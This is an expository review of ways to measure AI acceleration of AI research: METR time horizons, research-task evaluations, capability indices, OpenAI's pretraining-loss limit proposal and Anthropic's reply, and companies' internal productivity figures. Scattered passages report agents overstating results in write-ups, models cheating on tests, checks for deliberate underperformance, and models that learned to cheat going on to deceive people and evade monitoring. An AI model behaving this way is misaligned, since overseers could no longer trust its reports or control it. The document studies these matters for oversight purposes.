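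METR has used some of its newer tasks to evaluate models before release. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran an open-ended research task called Sunlight, which ends in a written report, a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) then judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain.

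The growth rate has held up better under scrutiny than the individual horizons. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). According to the March note, about 15% of the tasks were public at the time. Excluding them made little difference to most 50% horizons, but it cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40% because of its high RE-Bench scores. Errors in the human times probably also inflated the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers them by 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

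*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published shortly after the November update, reached a similar conclusion. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Adjusting for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because using only successful times underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

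At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. A threshold of 100 hours, for example, could therefore trip four months early or late even if the tests were run well. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Because they work faster, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

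### The objection that the tasks are unrealistic

The time horizon graph is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Critics reply that the tasks are too artificial to support that conclusion. Real work often has unclear aims and depends on other people, and the person doing it knows things that no task description contains.

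METR agrees with much of this and has tried to measure the difference. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works or whether resources run short. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their performance on these improved about as fast as on the less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau. However, even the messiest tasks had an automatic score, so the experiment couldn't cover work without one.

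METR also gave people and agents a small set of real tasks from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with their measured time horizons when task length was based on the contractors' times, but not when it was based on the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project well. That is the more relevant comparison for internal use, because an AI company's researchers know their own code.

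Automatic scoring also overstates models' ability. On real software tasks, agents' code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The models of 2026 are much stronger, but working code can still lack the documentation, tests or structure that colleagues need.

Rein gives three reasons for emphasizing software. First, the dangers that most worry METR, including automated AI R&D, depend on software skills. Second, AI developers also concentrate on these skills, and if their methods are general, progress in other fields may follow. Third, programs are much easier to check than essays. The first reason is a good one for a tripwire on AI research, since a model doesn't need unrelated skills, such as writing novels, to speed up the development of its successor. The third is a matter of convenience, and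 it biases the sample towards work that is easy to check.

The most damaging comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is between METR's chart and real work. Naam used scores on a capability index to extend the chart and estimated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. From OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of models, he derives a horizon in real work of about 12 minutes, and his figure for Google is about 9 minutes. The estimate from the chart is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. When he compares matched models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

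Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% success, and if the usual ratio of five holds, the 80% horizon would be between five and six hours. Another part may come from whose time is counted, if the companies use the time their own experts would need. These two adjustments could account for most of the difference. They don't explain Naam's other finding, that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A tripwire could allow for a constant gap between test and workplace with a higher threshold. But if the gap keeps widening, a given horizon will correspond to less and less ability in practice, and the tripwire will trigger too early.

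### Research without an answer key

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, notes that agents' success on easily checked tasks has led to speculation that recursive self-improvement is close. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested the parts of research that such tasks leave out.

In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which is also scored automatically but requires the model to come up with the research idea. Epoch chose a recent training method that people had invented and the models had not seen. It let the models spend thousands of dollars on experiments to find an equally good method, then scored each model's improvement as a share of the human method's. For example, if the human method had cut errors by ten percentage points, a model whose method cut them by five would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and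 Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which also matters for oversight because a busy team may read only the write-up.

This task is close to an ideal tripwire in one respect: it measures invention with a score that can rise gradually, say from 2% to 15% to 80%, and give warning along the way. The bar is also high, because Epoch compared the models with a method that worked, and people try many that don't. A model could therefore score well below 100% and still be as productive as an ordinary researcher. The scores are only preliminary, since they cover one method and two models.

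Such a test will be hard to keep up to date. Epoch also tried two newer models whose training data already included the method, and they did better, though neither fully solved the task. Each new test therefore needs a discovery too recent to be in the training data, and a company may train its own models on a discovery before the public learns of it. If AI takes over more of the research, there will also be fewer purely human discoveries to compare with.

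Kirgis and colleagues dropped the automatic score in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was on personas and the other on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and open web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

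The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4 for originality, and the agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. The agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

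According to the logs, both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had AI reviewers comment on their drafts over dozens of rounds, and these self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's technical rules. Better software around the model could probably fix the neglected budgets and page limits, but it is less clear how to get an agent to act on a correct list of its paper's faults.

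Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is an unlikely explanation. But the result dates from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since.

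The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough to be accepted at a workshop. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

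People chose the research question in both studies, but in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) an agent chose its own and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low in novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence of quality. The study does show that an agent can choose a question and finish a paper without human input, and that it is possible to test this.

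### Which requirements these tests meet

No existing test satisfies all six requirements for a tripwire benchmark. Tests that a program scores and tests that experts grade have nearly opposite strengths:

| Requirement | Tasks with an automatic score, such as METR's time horizon set | Open-ended questions with expert graders, as in Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All five research activities | Coding and running experiments, with some analysis | All except choosing a direction |
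| Realistic time and compute | Mostly hours, with modest compute | Days and thousands of dollars |
| Room above current scores | Little in the early designs, more in the new tasks | Plenty |
| Hard to fake | Secret tasks limit memorising | Unpublished questions limit memorising |
| Comparable across companies | Yes, if one tester puts equal effort into each model | Poor, because questions and graders differ |
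| A tested link to faster progress | No | No |

The benchmarks cover less of AI R&D than one would expect from their number. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI R&D, grouped them into six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. RE-Bench, by comparison, has seven problems, all in engineering. Epoch's list could serve as a checklist for a future benchmark, although the ratings are Epoch's judgement rather than measurements.

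Secret tasks don't help against a model that does badly on purpose, or a company that wants it to. One partial remedy is to review the model's reasoning. In 2025, METR had AI systems review the reasoning GPT-5 produced during its tests, and concluded with their help that the model was unlikely to be holding back. The review also found many cases of cheating, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. This check only works if the tester can see the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

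An evaluator can run an automatically scored set of tasks on every new model in a week or two, while a shadow evaluation takes experts days of reading and requires a supply of unpublished papers. A rise in the automatic score could therefore be the signal to run a shadow evaluation. However, a company that waits for the experts' verdict before deciding on restrictions would have to keep staff from using the model in the meantime. Otherwise, the risk could arise before the test is finished.

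The most serious gap is that benchmark scores have not been linked to real acceleration of AI research, and METR's practice reflects this. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests.

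## Capability indices and pretraining loss

A benchmark of research tasks covers only part of research and soon becomes too easy. Capability indices and pretraining loss are more general measures that stay usable for longer. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting unseen text, measured before the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. Neither measure requires the model to do research, so their value for a tripwire depends on how closely they track research ability.

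### How an index joins different benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate quickly, scores from different years don't form a single trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by fitting one statistical model to the results of about 200 AI models on about 40 benchmarks. The ECI uses their method.

The method assumes that each AI model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A logistic function links these to the expected score:

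score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. To go from 27% to 73%, a model has to gain two units of ability if the slope is 1, but only one unit if the slope is 2.

A small invented example shows how benchmarks of different difficulty end up on one scale. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and only one of the three models took both:

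| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

Setting the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 gives the scale a starting point. A score of 27% on that benchmark then puts the old model at -1, and 88% puts the middle model at 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above the model, at 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts the model one unit above it, at 4. The old and new models are therefore five units apart, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores: about 2% for the old model on the hard benchmark and 98% for the new model on the easy one. Real scores are noisy and partly inconsistent, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together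 fit them best.

The zero point and unit size of a capability index are arbitrary. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's index and then 150 after a change of scale.

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use as the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal and public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. METR also has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe its method in an appendix to their November update.

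An index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so nobody has to run every test on every model. But a company could easily stay below a threshold by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model does worst, so a tripwire would need a fixed list of tests.

### Unequal steps

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 40, but on a capability index, ten points at one level may be a much larger gain in ability than ten points at another.

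Part of the reason is the logistic function. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equals one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results equally well, but they would put the models at different distances from each other. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so another curve would change the details but not the broad trend.

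Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks themselves, because their designers choose tasks that separate the models of the day. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from low scores to high ones as quickly as before, and the index could show steady progress. The statistical method can correct for this through the benchmarks' slopes, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of exactly the same shape. Lewis finds that assumption dubious, and real benchmarks follow the curve only approximately.

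Epoch AI's results on whether AI progress has accelerated depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But an index that Epoch built from a single benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed none. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

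How much Lewis's objection matters to a tripwire depends on the rule. "Restrict any model that scores above 170" requires only that the index put models in roughly the right order, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks can do this. "Restrict internal use if the index rises twice as fast as last year" also requires a one-point rise to represent the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. The first rule still has a weakness. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so adding benchmarks can change the scores of old models, and a model could cross the threshold without any change in its abilities. Freezing the set of benchmarks would prevent this, but then they would saturate.

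### From index points to research

A capability index measures a general tendency to score well, which Lewis compares to IQ. IQ predicts job performance moderately well, but it would not be sensible to hire a researcher on IQ alone. Davidson observes that a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in research labour, which suggests that a few points can matter a great deal. However, the gain in research productivity per point is very uncertain. At 9% per point, Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, a ten-point rise makes AI R&D about 2.4 times as productive. At 15% per point, the level they calculated for self-sustaining acceleration, the same rise makes it four times as productive.

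An average over many benchmarks is also a poor measure of a specialized model. If a company trained a model mainly to improve the company's training software, the model's research ability could rise a lot while its scores in law, chemistry and general knowledge hardly changed. An index of only research-related tests would be more sensitive to this, but it would not measure research skills that those tests leave out.

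An index could be more useful for detecting acceleration. In simulations with artificial data, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Frontier models have gained 16.6 points a year on the ECI, according to the Epoch trend cited in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At double that pace, they would gain another five to eight points before the change was detected. The simulations assumed one sudden change, and Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration may be gradual. Detection would also take longer for models that a company keeps internal, unless the company supplied their scores as soon as it had them.

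Detecting an acceleration would not show what caused it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling, but only from late 2025. Many observers attribute the later break to coding agents helping with research. Nobody explained the earlier break that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Index scores alone cannot settle this, because either cause would produce the same bend in the curve, and this is a serious limitation for a tripwire meant to detect AI speeding up its own development.

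### Loss and perplexity

The second measure, pretraining loss, does not use benchmarks. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. Testers measure its loss on text that was not in its training data. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

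Suppose that a passage has four tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 |
| Third | 80% | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 |

The average, 1.15, is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. For example, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum.

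### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this number to set limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, since text a model predicts well takes less space to store. He therefore sees progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI.

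To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last two columns of this table convert them into perplexity and into the (geometric) average probability that the model gives to the correct token:

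| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solves open problems in mathematics differ by less than a quarter of a unit on this scale, so a threshold would have to be precise to the second decimal place.

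OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 on, the company has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of training. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, called the private codebase "a very good held out" and joked that a model is its loss on that code.

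According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the proposal would have each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment with loss as the tripwire. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea of agreed limits a week later.

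Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It still has plenty of room to fall, while most benchmarks saturate within a year or two. A company can measure it on a base model before training the model to act as an agent. The test requires no tools or internet access, so it carries none of the danger of OpenAI's ExploitGym runs. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. METR's Ajeya Cotra, also quoted there, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

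It is hard to know where to set the limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI can say that groundbreaking mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76 because that has already happened, but its expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a vague forecast. A company that wanted to stop just before models could run its research would not know at which loss to stop.

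### The steep fall of 2026

OpenAI's figures also show an unexpected change in February 2026, when pretraining loss began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

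Some of the contrast may come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If a passage has 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 270. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 250 larger tokens spreads that total over fewer tokens, so the loss per token rises to 1.08 although the model predicts the passage no worse. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress after GPT-4 and made the earlier trend look too flat, but it would not explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer.

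The fall may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of methods, and then trained several larger models in quick succession on computers it already had. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the default hypothesis. It fits Mowshowitz's reading of the curve, in which pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, part of the fall is a one-time catch-up, and a company that extrapolated from it would expect to reach its next limit sooner than it actually would.

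The capability indices give another reason for caution. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break when the loss does. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a short note of December 5. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mostly from better reasoning and its later gains more from better prediction, in which case the index could rise steadily while loss first stalled and then dropped. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

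### Kaplan's reply

The Anthropic curve came from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who responded to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he shared the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

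The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and work as agents. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures with which Kaplan illustrated this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

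GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina, 极客慢生活 (2026) also argues that a limit on loss alone could block the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

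The AECI relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which will favour models like o1 and o3 if they resemble the tasks that companies use in reinforcement learning. But the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, and reasoning models clearly advanced coding and mathematics, which matter for AI research.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the number without changing the model's ability, by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. No company would do something so crude, but a slightly worse score on one kind of text could be enough to stay on the permitted side of a limit. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each company measures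 loss on its own private code. For the same reason, Kaplan argues, one can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each company.

Testing every model on the same text would solve part of this problem. Ivanov did this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using text newer than their training data and correcting for different tokenizers. A tester with access to companies' base models could do the same, but would need new text each time, and each company would have to let the tester see the probabilities its model assigns to the text.

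The third objection is that companies barred from lowering their loss will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan wrote "may be a more dangerous path" in a post quoted by The Rupture Brief. A model trained this way may learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations outside their training. A limit on loss could therefore slow one source of capability but make the resulting models harder to trust.

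Pachocki's proposed limits could include other measurements, so this objection is weaker against them than against a limit on loss alone. The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Pachocki treats prediction as the foundation and the other techniques as ways to use it, while Kaplan's figures show that those techniques can add more to a model's index score than two or three years of pretraining did at OpenAI.

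### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

If models keep improving at a constant loss, a limit that is safe today may be too loose next year. Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from two things, the log-perplexity of its base model and its release date:

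ECI = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × date.

The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula fits the data well. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. This is some evidence against another criticism of OpenAI's curve, that loss on code exaggerates progress because recent models train on more code.

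Ivanov concludes that if the result also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that this might still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount of slowdown. But he doubts that the estimate would hold under a limit, because companies would move staff and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Progress in reinforcement learning could then be faster than in his sample, or slower if it needs ever better base models. His sample of nineteen models from a handful of developers can't show which effect would be larger.

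At Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% per point, a year's drift of 6.9 points would make AI R&D about 80% more productive even if loss did not change. That calculation combines two uncertain estimates and assumes that research productivity follows the general index. Still, a company that relied on a loss limit would have to tighten it regularly and would need some other measure to determine by how much.

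### Stand-ins for research ability

A capability index is a better guide than pretraining loss to what a finished model can do, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Most of those effects are on coding and reasoning, which make up much of the work in AI R&D. An index typically errs by averaging over too many abilities, so it rises with progress unrelated to research and underrates a model built specifically for research.

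Loss is a weaker guide to research ability, since o1 and GPT-4o would count as equals by this measure. It is useful because a company knows a base model's loss before months of further training, and well before using the model internally as an agent. An unusually large drop in loss is therefore a reason to prepare stricter tests and containment for the model that this training produces. A small drop doesn't justify weaker precautions, because o3 came from a base model hardly better at prediction than GPT-4o's.

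Nobody has published the data needed to estimate research ability from pretraining loss or a capability index. This would require each internal model's loss and index score, along with a record of how much the model helped the company's researchers. Instead of a single limit, Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage. Loss and the index are both substitutes for the last of these, which a company can try to measure directly from the work of its own staff.

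## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

An AI company knows how much code its models write, what its agents cost, how many experiments its researchers run, and how good each new model is. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures, and METR examined many more at Anthropic. The figures can differ widely and still be compatible, because each measures a different step between using AI and getting a better model. At Anthropic, engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, staff say AI makes them 12 times faster, and METR thinks the models are improving about twice as fast as before.

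Chan and colleagues sort the metrics they propose by what a company could learn from them:

| Question | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Staff surveys; how researchers divide their time; how the company divides its computing power; the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people |
| How fast is AI progressing? | Scores on AI R&D tests; randomised trials that compare people and AI; the number of researchers |
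| Can people still oversee the research? | AI use in high-stakes decisions; reviews of errors that people missed; incidents in which an AI subverted its instructions or controls; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |

A company can easily track its researcher headcount and spending, but looking back at missed errors takes the most work. Chan and colleagues don't trust any single metric, but think several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, they would be seriously concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in the AI's work. They also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, because a speed-up is more dangerous if safety research doesn't speed up too.

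### Code, spending and experiments

Most published figures measure how much of the work AI does. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This share is a good sign of adoption but a poor measure of speed. If AI writes 95% of the code, its users might be working twice or twenty times as fast, and the share can hardly rise any further.

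The amount of code each person merges into the company's shared codebase has no such ceiling. At Anthropic, it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

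Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But the company would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the fixes did not free up that time for more important work.

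OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output per day, at the prices outside customers pay. For the heaviest-using tenth, the figure was above $7,000. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. These figures measure input, so a day an agent spends on a useless idea counts as much as a day that produces an important improvement.

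The number of experiments per person is closer to research output, and at OpenAI it reached a record in August. But the company's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, and researchers would have used it to run more experiments anyway. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because agents can't do some of the work and computing power is limited.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into categories from Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers now ask each other for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. According to an AI classifier, agents succeeded more often in July than in January. However,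 over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded. The rate also depends on which tasks users choose to give Claude, so it can rise because they have learned to avoid tasks it does badly, or fall because they have started giving it more ambitious ones.

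Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement with its own records. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A version of Claude that was shown how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen poorly, the results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. They do show improvement on a part of research that public benchmarks hardly cover, and only a company with such records could have run the test.

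### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the original time horizon study, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function. If *C* is the amount of code a researcher produces, *O* the amount of other work, and *β* the share of time that went to coding before AI, research output is

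*C*^*β* × *O*^(1 − *β*).

If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. When half of the time is spent on coding, *β* is 1/2, so eight times as much code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

The formula assumes a certain degree to which code can replace other work. At one extreme, code and other work might be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. At the other, they might be like butter and margarine. Kwa repeated the calculation with different degrees of replacement, letting researchers shift their time to wherever it was most productive:

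| How well code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Speed-up per hour of coding needed to explain eight times as much code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| As in Cobb–Douglas (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well (3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The result hardly changes with how well code is assumed to replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers shift to the other work, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much code in the little time left. If it replaces other work well, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest coding speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. Kwa notes that this stability is partly luck, because it holds when the amount of code has grown by a factor of about 7.4 and disappears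 as the factor moves away from that.

The share of time spent on coding affects the result more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people, but he is unsure of it. The formula gives 1.9 times as much research at 30% and 4.3 times at 70%.

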